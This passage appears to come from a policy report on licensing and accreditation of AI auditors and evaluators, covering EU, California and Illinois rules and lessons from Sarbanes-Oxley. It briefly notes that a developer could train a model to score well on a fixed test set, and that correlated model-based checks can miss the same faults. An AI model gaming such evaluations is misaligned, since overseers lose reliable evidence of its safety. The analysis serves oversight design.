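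Four reports are too few to establish how often auditors across the EU qualified their conclusions or withheld them. *Doing Audits Right* cites many other first-round audits, including those of YouTube, Snapchat, Google Search and the App Store. A study of one round also can't show whether auditors become stricter as they learn how a platform works, or more lenient as they grow comfortable with the company. The Act makes it possible to compare rounds, because the same platforms publish reports on the same duties every year. However, researchers have to work from the public versions, from which companies can redact confidential information.

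### Does a mandate produce the minimum?

In their guidelines for policymakers, O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology warn that a legal mandate tends to produce only the minimum it requires. O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that assessors can then find it harder to persuade a company to make more fundamental changes.

There is plenty of evidence for this from New York. Auditors said clients often asked first whether the audit was worth the money. Most of the published reports that Wright and colleagues read gave the required tables with minimal explanation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that took part in the interview study, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing system that made hiring fairer.

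But many New York employers may have done less than the minimum, because they could decide for themselves whether the law covered them and faced little risk of enforcement by the city. This problem of scope and enforcement would exist even if the required audit were excellent. Some companies did more than the law required. In the first month, Wright and colleagues found five audits from software vendors that had no duty to publish them and probably did so because an audit helped them sell to employers. One employer said it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs. Neither study measured how many audits companies had commissioned before the law, so they can't show whether the mandate replaced better voluntary work.

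Kokotajlo, discussing rushed testing, made the opposing argument that evaluators have no bargaining power without a mandate. Bauer-Kahan similarly told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing their models as a performance to reassure the public.

New York's experience shows that a mandate alone gives auditors little power. The city's law brought them some customers, but it didn't require vendors to give them data or clients to publish their findings. The DSA is stronger on both points because it binds the company that holds the data and requires it to cooperate. Even so, a mandate helps auditors as a group more than it helps any one of them, because a platform that has to hire an auditor can still replace a demanding one with a more lenient one. The Gujarat audits were compulsory all along, but they became more truthful only under the new rules.

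Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can instead use a report from an outside "skilled person" to investigate a possible violation or understand a service's risks. Because the report goes to a regulator that wants the answer, the expert has a reason to look harder than a client might like. But the report covers only the questions Ofcom thinks to ask, so it can't fully replace a regular audit.

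The harm from developers doing only the minimum also depends on what the law requires. If a law required 20 business days of testing for a new frontier model, even minimal compliance would give evaluators five times as long as SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra. The danger is greater when the law prescribes the test itself. A law can reasonably require the same calculation for hiring tools every year, but a frontier developer could train a model to do well on a fixed set of questions, and the questions would soon be out of date anyway. For frontier models, legislators would do better to set the testing time, the access and the duty to publish, and let evaluators choose the tests. Evaluators could also file their reports directly with a regulator, so that clients can't withhold results they dislike.

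## Licensing, registration and accreditation of auditors

If a law lets evaluators choose their tests, someone has to decide who counts as an evaluator. New York City's law largely left that decision to employers. A registry would put auditors' names and methods on a public list. Licensing goes further by requiring an authority to approve auditors before they can work. Accreditation is formal recognition by a supervisory body that an auditor is competent and impartial.

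### Which systems need a notified body

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules for auditors, but they affect fewer systems than its long list of high-risk uses suggests. Companies that supply AI for hiring or education assess their own products. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are currently the only ones on that list that can need a notified body (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026, the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the Act). *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) overstates the role of notified bodies by saying that they also evaluate hiring and education systems.

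The Act also covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. An AI component of such a product is high-risk if it performs a safety function and the product law requires an outside assessment. An assessment required only because the product might cause radio interference doesn't count.

Some product laws let manufacturers skip the notified body if they follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance. The Omnibus keeps that option, but manufacturers must also follow harmonised standards or official specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those AI standards are late, and until they or equivalent specifications exist, manufacturers can't use the option, so more of them will need a notified body.

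### Becoming a notified body

An organisation becomes a notified body in several steps:

1. It sets up a legal entity in a member state and applies to that country's notifying authority. A body already approved under a product law can reuse its documents, and some product laws allow a single application for both approvals.
2. The authority checks the applicant against Article 31 of the AI Act, which covers independence, competence, confidentiality and insurance.
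3. If the applicant passes, the authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states. It uses codes to specify which products, biometric systems and underlying technologies the body may assess. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure* adds that the notification must include evidence of competence.
4. The Commission and the other countries have two weeks to object if the applicant has an accreditation certificate, or two months if it relies on other evidence.
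5. After approval, the body has to keep its documents up to date. The Commission investigates if there is reason to doubt its competence, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*.

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 31* page requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. The body, its top managers and its assessors can't help design, develop or market high-risk AI, and they can't sell consultancy that conflicts with their assessments.

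These rules don't apply to evaluators of frontier models. If they did, Goodfire would have to show that Anthropic's investment left it independent enough to assess OpenAI, and Faculty would have difficulty assessing Anthropic while its parent company, Accenture, helps customers adopt Claude.

Demonstrating competence costs a notified body more than demonstrating independence. It must always have access to enough technical, scientific, legal and administrative staff with relevant experience. It can hire outside specialists, but its own staff must know enough to judge their work, so it must pay for expertise even in months without clients. It also needs liability insurance unless its government accepts the liability or carries out the assessments itself.

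Staff must keep what they learn secret from everyone except the notifying authority. An assessor who discovers a dangerous fault can therefore tell that authority without asking the provider. But under OpenAI's published contract excerpts, an evaluator would need permission to voluntarily warn a regulator. Neither arrangement ensures that the public learns about the fault.

### What the 2026 delay changes

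The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules for biometric systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union blamed late standards and slow national preparations, which had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported in 2025 that some member states were behind in appointing the authorities that approve notified bodies. Even a well-qualified applicant can't become a notified body if its country has no authority to process the application.

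The Omnibus therefore lets bodies already approved under product laws assess AI in those products before they are approved under the AI Act. Their existing approval must have included checks of their independence and general competence, and they must apply under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Until then, the number of bodies approved under the AI Act is a poor guide to how many can assess AI products. Biometric systems are not covered by this arrangement because they have no older product law under which assessors could already have been approved.

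The transition could still leave a gap. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the product rules apply. The article sets only the deadline for applying and doesn't cover bodies still waiting for a decision. A body that applied on the last day might not be approved by August 2028, when the rules take effect and manufacturers most need approved bodies.

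The delay gives bodies more time to recruit and train, but it also postpones their income. A body that hired AI specialists for 2026 may have to pay them for more than a year before clients have to buy an assessment. Demand could also start slowly, because manufacturers have a reason to launch before the new rules apply. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold even one unit of a system by then, it can keep selling that model without certification as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

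### Certifying companies and choosing evaluators

Companies can also seek a voluntary certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which a company controls its use of AI. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for the firms that issue these certificates. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management system certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers from also selling consultancy on such systems. Accreditation bodies can use these two certifier standards to decide whether a certifier is competent and impartial.

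A certifier examines how a company manages AI, so a company with excellent procedures could be certified and still release a model that helps people make weapons. The certificate is useful evidence of good management, but customers could easily mistake it for evidence that the model is safe.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) argues that auditing rules wrongly treat independence as something an auditor either has or lacks. It proposes grades from 0 to 3 for the auditor's relationship with the client. A company reviewing itself gets 0, a second team in the same reporting line gets 1, and a separate organisation that the client pays gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the client appoints and pays it, and it has enforceable rights of access. Clients normally choose and pay their notified bodies, so even a body that meets every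 rule in Article 31 would get 2.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has much lighter requirements for evaluators of the most capable models. Evaluators need expertise in the risk being tested, experience evaluating models and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect any commercially sensitive information they need. The developer decides whether an evaluator meets these criteria, so no authority has to approve the evaluator first.

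A developer that signs the Code can go without an outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process. It can also do so if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment.

The second exception is reasonable in a field with so few specialists, since an unqualified evaluator could give false reassurance. But the developer sets the terms of the job. If good evaluators turn it down because it allows only four days of testing and gives them no right to publish, the developer could report that it found nobody suitable. The EU's AI Office could guard against this by asking to see the terms offered and the candidates' reasons for refusing.

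### California's two laws

In September 2026 California adopted a compulsory registry for some auditors and an optional designation for others. Under the registry law (reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026), anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered AI audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. This probably includes a review of whether a developer follows the safety framework that California requires it to publish, but not a set of virology questions on its own.

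To register, auditors list their certifications, the laws they audit under, the standards they apply, and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. They can redact trade secrets. There is no exam, and the state must display a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. The registry will therefore help clients compare auditors more than it will keep out bad ones, at least until the agency adopts stricter rules.

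The law places more demands on auditors once they start work. They must use people with the right skills, refuse work if a financial or personal interest could impair their independence, and never audit something they designed or operated. People working on an audit may not discuss a job with the client. A similar rule would have barred the METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic, which AEF-1's checklist missed. Auditors also can't assign anyone who worked for the client on the same subject in the past 12 months.

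Each report must state the results, the evidence for them, possible remedies, and any important gaps in the auditor's access. The report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Auditors must also keep the report and its supporting evidence for at least ten years. If a developer's contract required an evaluator to destroy all its transcripts after a test, the contract could conflict with that duty, so the two sides would have to agree on secure storage instead.

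The agency will set an annual fee that can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analysis reported an estimated cost of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. If 50 auditors shared $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, while 500 would pay $10,000 each. The agency could charge much less, because the law doesn't require it to recover the whole cost from auditors.

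Auditors that break the rules can lose their registration and be referred to the attorney general, but they first get written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Members of the public can report misconduct, and auditors can't punish employees who do so with good reason. An auditor's staff are more likely than a client to know that a test never took place.

Under CalMatters' text of the new law, licensed accountants who follow their profession's own standards count as meeting its independence rules, and its reporting rules too if they cover the required subjects. The state accountancy board, not the agency, investigates complaints against them. This avoids making accountants follow two similar sets of rules. The law makes no such allowance for specialist AI evaluators, even though accountancy exams don't test whether someone can find a hidden flaw in a model.

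The second law creates a designation called independent verification organisation (IVO). Under the text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and application process. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications, benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff and are free from the client's control. Clients may pay an IVO market rates, but payment can't depend on the result.

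IVOs must report each year on their methods and on changes in governance or funding that affect their independence. They may redact trade secrets and security information, but they must describe each redaction and keep the original for five years. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, including for poor cybersecurity, false statements and conflicts of interest.

No developer has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, whether an audit followed a recognised standard is relevant but doesn't decide the case. This is much weaker than the protection from lawsuits that Fathom proposed, so developers have less reason to hire an IVO, but also less reason to look for a lenient one.

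An earlier, broader version of the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of legal compliance, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. California may revisit the issue. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether to require embedded evaluators at the most advanced developers and set standards for an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

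### Illinois and the federal bill

With SB 315, Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. The auditor checks the developer's compliance and internal controls. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence, conflict-of-interest screening, and publication of the report.

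The law also requires the developer to give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to Wilson Sonsini. An auditor could therefore compare a public safety framework with the full version and see whether the redactions change its meaning. Most frontier evaluators have to negotiate for such access.

Law firms describe the scope of the audits differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says auditors will examine the models' risks and the measures against them. DLA Piper (2026) quotes narrower wording, under which the audit covers compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks. Developers write their own frameworks, so if a developer promised only one week of biological testing, an auditor might have to find that it had complied, even if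 the auditor thought a week was far too short. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the developer needs only to have "substantially complied", so auditors will also have to decide which failures are serious enough to matter.

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have long-established standards with almost the same name, but AI safety has no long-established equivalent. Accounting firms could therefore find it easier to show that they follow recognised procedures, and specialist evaluators to show that they understand frontier models, so joint teams may be the most practical answer.

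MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the field has about a year and a half to build the expertise the law needs. The number of audits should be manageable. If five developers each needed a six-person team for four months, as in Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, the audits would take ten person-years annually, a few percent of a workforce of several hundred. Finding specialists without conflicts of interest could be harder, because many have worked for the developers or hope to keep testing their models.

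Developers pay fees that help fund the Illinois scheme. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $3 million per violation, and private citizens can't sue under the law, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

| | EU notified body | California registered auditor | California IVO | Illinois auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required for | Some biometric systems and AI products | Audits of controls needed to comply with state law | Nothing | Large frontier developers, every year |
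| Start | December 2027 for biometrics, August 2028 for products | January 2029 | Criteria due by January 2028 | January 2028 |
| Independence | No ties to the provider or its competitors; no conflicting consultancy | No conflicting interests or job talks; limits on the client's former staff | No control by the client; no pay tied to results | Screening for conflicts |
| Who pays for the audit | Usually the provider | Usually the client | Client may pay market rates | Developer hires the auditor |
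| Legal risk | Liability insurance; loss of approval | Loss of registration; referral to the attorney general | Loss of designation | Developers face penalties of up to $3 million per violation |

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would write testing requirements into federal law. In September 2026 Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote on it. A federal law could spare auditors from meeting different rules in every state, but only if it replaced the state rules. O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that it will be very hard to create an international framework for evaluating commercial AI until the US has one.

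### The medical device precedent

The EU has already tightened its requirements for assessors of medical devices, which are known as notified bodies. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while holding a quality-system certificate from one of them, TÜV Rheinland. After the scandal, the EU began inspecting notified bodies more closely. Its Medical Device Regulation, which took full effect in May 2021, then required all of them to reapply under stricter rules.

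There were roughly 80 notified bodies for medical devices in the early 2010s. When the European Commission proposed giving manufacturers more time in January 2023, it counted only 36 under the new regulation. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed about 8,100 applications and the bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates, leaving an average of about 170 unfinished applications per body. Certification often took 13 to 18 months. The EU eventually let many older devices stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk.

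Stricter approval was only one cause of the backlog. The regulation also required more evidence from manufacturers, and some of them applied late. But reviews were always likely to take longer with fewer assessors and more to check. In the meantime, the extension kept devices with older certificates on sale, so patients had to wait for some of the benefit of the stricter rules.

It is harder to tell whether the new assessments are better. Counting the certificates a body refuses isn't enough, because a strict body might refuse good devices as well as bad ones. Researchers would need to compare failures among similar devices that passed under the old rules and the new ones, and follow them long enough for problems to appear, which can take years with an implant.

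The AI Act's single application and temporary powers could prevent some of the same delays. They will matter most for AI-enabled medical devices. Assessors of these devices have to understand both medicine and machine learning, and many of them come from bodies that still have a backlog of ordinary devices.

### Screening for conflicts and for skill

Licensing is better suited to excluding auditors that lack independence than those that lack skill, because an authority can check who owns an auditor, what else it sells and where its staff used to work. If the licence also bars auditors from selling consultancy to clients they audit, an honest firm can refuse a client that wants both without losing the business to a licensed competitor, which would have to refuse too.

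Skill is harder to check because the field disagrees about what counts as good work. Verma and colleagues list the lack of standard tools and metrics among the main obstacles to AI auditing. At a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called a registry "premature" for similar reasons, according to Citizen Portal. The Chamber has an interest in delay because it represents businesses that might have to pay for audits. Its point about standards is still fair. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied in effect that businesses depend on audited accounts and that registered AI auditors could earn similar trust.

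A demanding application process isn't necessarily a good test of an auditor's ability. Consider a hypothetical case in which 40 organisations apply for a licence, 30 good and 10 weak. If the authority tests their skill well, it might reject 8 weak applicants and 3 good ones. Weak auditors would then make up 7% of those licensed, down from 25% of applicants, and a tenth of the good applicants would be lost. If the authority mainly judges paperwork, it might reject 5 weak applicants and 12 good ones. Weak auditors would then make up 22% of those licensed, and 40% of the good applicants would be lost.

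One licence for all AI auditing would be especially hard to design. Evaluation can require experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, according to Jefferson Public Radio's description of the Center for Democracy and Technology's guidelines. Few organisations have experts in all of these fields. The EU's codes sensibly limit a body's approval to particular kinds of AI, so a small biology laboratory wouldn't have to prove that it can assess facial recognition.

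Licensing could also slow improvements in audit methods. An evaluator that needed approval for every new benchmark would be tempted to keep using an outdated one. California mostly avoids this by asking auditors to report changes rather than seek permission for them. Registered auditors have 90 days to update their information, and IVOs describe their methods every year.

The current rules also pay little attention to the AI systems that auditors use. If an auditor checks transcripts with a model from the same family as the one under test, both may overlook the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander model this with a correlation, *ρ*. When the developer's checks and the auditor each miss a share *p* of faults, the chance that both miss a particular fault is:

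*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two models each miss 20% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same 4% of faults. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 12%. An auditor with no financial ties to the developer could still have this problem. A licensing authority could ask auditors to disclose which models they rely on and to have people, or an unrelated model, repeat the most important checks.

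Governments can act on conflicts of interest now, because the evidence is mostly in contracts and employment records. To assess skill, they could start by issuing provisional licences for particular specialities and renew them only for auditors that do well in tests with planted faults. This would let new organisations qualify on their results without a long record of audits, and would prevent established firms from relying on their reputations.

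## What fixed compliance costs do to small evaluators

Established firms have advantages besides their reputation when they seek a licence. Much of the work of satisfying regulators, developers and standards bodies takes about as long in a small organisation as in a large one. An evaluator with ten staff and one with 400 both need a data-handling policy, an insurance contract and someone who understands California's registry.

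If an organisation spends *F* hours a year on legal, security and reporting work, and each of its *N* employees works *h* hours, compliance takes up this share of its time:

share = *F* ÷ (*N* × *h*)

If compliance takes a fixed 3,000 hours a year and each employee works 1,700 hours (both figures are illustrative), a ten-person evaluator loses about 18% of its 17,000 working hours, or nearly two full-time jobs. A 400-person firm loses about 0.4% of its 680,000 hours. The small evaluator may also lose its most valuable hours, because if it can't afford a lawyer, the biologist who writes its test questions may have to negotiate its contracts.

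### Which costs are fixed

Some compliance work recurs every year whatever the evaluator does, some comes with each engagement, and some with each jurisdiction. The table divides the 3,000 hours for a ten-person evaluator with six engagements a year in three jurisdictions. These figures are invented too.

| Cost | Examples | Hours now | Possible reform | Hours afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Security certificate, insurance, staff training | 1,200 | Neither reform below helps | 1,200 |
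| Per engagement | Contract, client's security check, disclosure forms | 6 × 200 = 1,200 | Shared contract terms and one joint security assessment | 6 × 100 = 600 |
| Per jurisdiction | Application, local reporting rules | 3 × 200 = 600 | Mutual recognition | 200 + 2 × 40 = 280 |
| Total | | 3,000 | | 2,080 |

Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's approval of an auditor, so the evaluator makes one full application and two short ones. The two reforms together would reduce the small evaluator's compliance time from 18% to 12%.

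The 0.4% figure is too low for many large firms. It applies to a 400-person firm with only six engagements, perhaps because AI evaluation is a sideline. If the firm had as many engagements per employee as the small evaluator, it would have 240 a year, and compliance would take about 7% of its time. Shared contracts would help both organisations in proportion to their work. The small evaluator's remaining disadvantage, about 10 percentage points, comes from the yearly and jurisdictional costs, so mutual recognition would narrow the gap more than shared contracts would.

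Accounting firms already deal with multiple jurisdictions. In a survey for *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), a study by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, some firms said that the difficulty of complying with several states' licensing rules made it harder to get more public company clients. Some smaller firms had merged or joined networks to increase their capacity.

AI evaluators could share a lawyer and a security officer in the same way. If four of them shared half their yearly compliance work, each would save another 450 hours. But their contracts would have to allow it, because the shared staff might learn the secrets of several competing developers. A small evaluator could also sell itself to a consultancy that already has these specialists, but it would then share the consultancy's commercial interests, as Faculty shares Accenture's interest in its Claude business.

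### How small the evaluators are

METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC. The 3,000 hours in the example would take at least 3.5% of their time. The six people from METR who work inside Anthropic are at least 12% of METR's staff, so one deep assessment can occupy a substantial share of a leading evaluator's staff.

Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026. With that much growth, the same 3,000 hours would fall from 22% of a company's staff time to 6%. Growth can therefore solve much of the fixed-cost problem, but only for evaluators that survive their early years.

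Evaluators are raising more money. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may spread a commitment over several years. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round the same month. But Kevin Werbach, who leads an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now".

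Evaluators that donors and investors already know can raise money for lawyers and security staff. A new evaluator has to meet many of the same demands before it has a record to show funders. Pooled funding could help by paying for a newcomer's first security assessment as well as for evaluations. There are only a few hundred experienced testers, and funding takes longer to increase that number.

### Who controls the resources

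Computing power and access to models also affect what a small evaluator can do. The framework that Adan and colleagues published in November 2026 divides control over an evaluation into design authority, which covers what the evaluation tests and how it scores the answers, and infrastructure authority, which covers the computing power, data, funding and model access.

Of the 12 African projects in the study, only two had both kinds of authority and a high degree of independence. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips. SAfriSenti, a South African project, had no outside funding and used its institutions' hardware with some rented computing. An independent evaluation can evidently be cheap, although SAfriSenti's reliance on volunteers to label its data limited its size.

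Others combined resources from several sources. IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, depended on short-term credits from five sources, each with a separate application. If each application takes 20 hours, a team spends 100 hours applying before it runs a test, and it has to apply again when the credits expire. All 12 projects ran on temporary resources. None documented a permanent team with its own computing power and several years to do its work.

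More computing power wouldn't always help. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a Spanish-led test of fetal ultrasound software, which ran on a single consumer-grade graphics chip. Hospital staff got co-author credit for collecting images but didn't design the test or analyse the results. Adan and colleagues conclude that the hospitals lacked expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation.

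National wealth doesn't fully explain the division either. Canada, like Kenya, has no record of running a model in any of the government institutes' three joint exercises. It isn't clear from published reports whether Canada chose not to run one.

None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented all of AEF-1's minimum conditions. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that few academic evaluations anywhere would. They object that such standards were drafted mostly by organisations that already had the necessary infrastructure. Evaluators that can't get 20 business days of access may also have the fewest staff to document why.

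Their evidence has limits. They selected the 12 projects from more than 200 candidate sources and relied on public documents, so an evaluator may still have had something the documents don't mention. They also admit that their definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests, which makes the link between independence and infrastructure partly true by definition.

The framework doesn't measure the hours or money that evaluators spend on compliance. Evaluators could supply those figures by recording their legal, security and reporting time separately from their testing time and publishing the totals. Developers' compliance costs would be a poor substitute because a company with thousands of employees can spread them over far more work.

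### The auditors who left after Sarbanes-Oxley

US financial auditing has a long record of what happens when a law suddenly raises the demands on small auditors. For nearly 25 years, American audit firms regulated themselves through peer review, checking one another's work. After Enron and other accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX), which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register and inspect firms that audit public companies.

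Many small firms stopped auditing companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. *Local and Regional Audit Firms and the Market for SEC Audits* (Read, Rama and Raghunandan, 2004) identified 47 local and regional firms that announced in 2002 and 2003 that they would give up all such work. Only eight had done so in the previous two years. Partners mainly blamed the prospect of stricter oversight by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), more expensive liability insurance, and closer scrutiny of the companies they audited. These answers don't show whether the firms that left were careful auditors, because a firm might dread inspections either for the extra paperwork or for fear of being caught doing careless work.

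Although the PCAOB's registration requirement drove some small firms away, many others registered even though they had no SEC clients. Their partners told Read and colleagues that they mainly wanted to signal their quality to private companies and nonprofits.

The 47 firms are only those whose decisions appeared in a particular type of SEC filing. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC clients left the market after the Act. They judged the auditors' quality in two ways:

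- whether an auditor had avoided its profession's peer reviews or failed to comply with PCAOB rules
- how severe the criticism was in its peer review and inspection reports

The auditors that left did worse work than those that stayed. DeFond and Lennox also found that the clients' next auditors were more likely to issue a going-concern opinion, a warning that a company may not be able to stay in business. They took this as a sign of better auditing and concluded that PCAOB inspections had improved quality by giving low-quality auditors a reason to leave.

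Their measures leave some doubt. A small firm could audit its clients carefully and still avoid a peer review because of the cost. A new auditor might also issue more warnings because it is cautious about clients it doesn't know. More warnings are an improvement only if enough of the companies that received them were in trouble.

Fargher, Jiang and Yu (2018), in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, checked the result using clients' discretionary accruals (the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgment) and the likelihood that clients later restated their accounts. On these measures, they did not find that the auditors that left were worse than the small firms that replaced them.

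Both results can be true, since the auditors that left may have been worse at following their profession's rules without producing detectably worse accounts. This is a reason not to rely on paperwork to identify weak AI evaluators. A licensing authority would see an evaluator's documents long before it could tell whether the evaluator had missed a dangerous fault.

*Has SOX Enhanced Non-Big 4 Auditors' Ability to Deal with Client Pressure?* is more favourable to the Act. It examined whether clients' accounts were more suspect when an auditor had a stronger financial tie to the client. This was true of the smallest auditors before the Act but not after it. The study links the poor quality before the Act to auditors that were not registered with the PCAOB. This suggests that tighter regulation made the remaining small auditors more independent, although a before-and-after comparison can't separate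 the effect of inspections from that of the Act's other reforms.

### Inspections since then

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have at least 100 public clients and every three years if they have fewer. A critical report can still do more damage to a small firm. Brian Daugherty, then at the University of Wisconsin, told Compliance Week that the hardest-hit firms typically have only one public client, which they tend to lose to another small firm that hasn't had a critical report. An AI evaluator that depends on one developer could lose that client in the same way if a licensing authority criticised its work, even if the fault was easy to fix.

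Audits seem to have been fairly good in the long run. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) found that the rate of serious misstatements in US public companies' accounts has been low since 2007 relative to the commonly used 5% threshold, and appears to have fallen. It estimates that the loss in market value around the disclosure of these errors was about 0.025% of the market's average annual value. These figures cover the whole market, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from small auditors leaving.

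CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) credits PCAOB inspections with substantial improvements since the Act but asks whether officials are now softening their findings about the largest firms. If so, the inspections, which once pushed out weak small auditors, could end up protecting the largest firms.

### Where the capacity went

Small companies could still find auditors after 600 auditors left the market. The four largest accounting firms (the Big Four) audited 1,606 companies with revenues below $100 million in 2002 and only 794 in 2006, according to GAO. Their share of these audits fell from 44% to 22%. Since the number of these companies hardly changed, midsize and smaller firms must have taken on roughly 800 more of them. About 75% of the smallest companies told GAO that they had enough auditors to choose from.

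The largest companies had much less choice. The Big Four audited 98% of companies with revenues above $1 billion in both years. About 90% of the large companies in GAO's survey said they wouldn't consider a smaller firm because it lacked capacity. Over 70% of midsize and smaller firms weren't trying to win large clients. Firms most often cited finding staff as an obstacle to expansion.

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share of the market. Ten equal firms would give an index of 1,000, and a monopoly would give 10,000. ProMarket reports that the index for auditors of the smallest public companies fell from 1,400 in 2002 to about 800 in 2006, roughly the equivalent of going from seven equal firms to 12 or 13. It also reports that the economists Gerakos and Syverson found concentration rising when they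 averaged the index across industries. A market can therefore become more competitive for small clients while other clients have fewer realistic choices.

The number of registered auditors is also a poor measure of capacity. *The Landscape of Auditing in U.S. Capital Markets*, a study of 2003 to 2023 by Bourveau, Fluharty-Jaidee and colleagues, found that the number of firms registered with the PCAOB dropped sharply after 2010. Most of the firms that left had done little auditing of public companies, so their departure didn't necessarily reduce the choice of auditors.

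Some of the cost fell on organisations that the Act didn't regulate. The Act required auditors to check large public companies' internal controls, the procedures that catch errors and fraud, which suddenly raised demand for accountants. *Regulatory Spillovers in Common Audit Markets* (Duguay, Minnis and Sutherland, 2019) found that private companies became about 12% less likely to give banks financial reports that an outside accountant had examined or helped prepare. When an audit firm started doing the new checks, its nonprofit clients' fees rose by an extra 5.4%, more than doubling the usual increase.

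The effects were stronger for organisations whose financial year ended in December, because their audits fell in accountants' busiest season. That supports the explanation that accountants were in short supply. The seasonal difference shrank as more accountants entered the market.

Some firms then focused on public companies, while others took on more nonprofits. The number of auditors with at least five nonprofit clients rose from 54 to 68, and concentration in that market more than halved. Duguay and colleagues suggest that some firms that gave up public companies may have moved into this work, in which case their capacity was not lost.

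Higher fees also helped pay for the extra work. GAO reports that fees rose significantly, and that people in the market attributed the increase to expanded requirements and the higher cost of hiring and training staff. Public company officials generally said that audit quality had improved.

### Higher average quality, fewer audits

When weak auditors leave, average audit quality rises even if nobody does better work, but the total number of problems found can still fall.

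Imagine 20 evaluators that each test five different models a year, 100 in total, and that each model has one serious fault. Fifteen of the evaluators are good and find 70% of the faults in the models they test. The other five are weak and find 30%, so the whole group finds 60 faults. New compliance costs then force out all five weak evaluators and three good ones. The remaining 12 find 70% of the faults in the models they test, up from the group's earlier average of 60%, but they can test only 60 models, so the total number of faults found falls from 60 to 42.

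To find 60 faults again, the remaining evaluators would have to complete about 86 assessments a year. They could do that by hiring enough of the people who had left. If those people joined AI developers instead, the field would lose their work. But the old system was already missing 40 faults, often in models that received a clean report, and 17 or 18 of those faults were in models assessed by the weak evaluators. Removing a weak evaluator does more good when developers and customers strongly trust its reports.

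### How far the comparison fits AI

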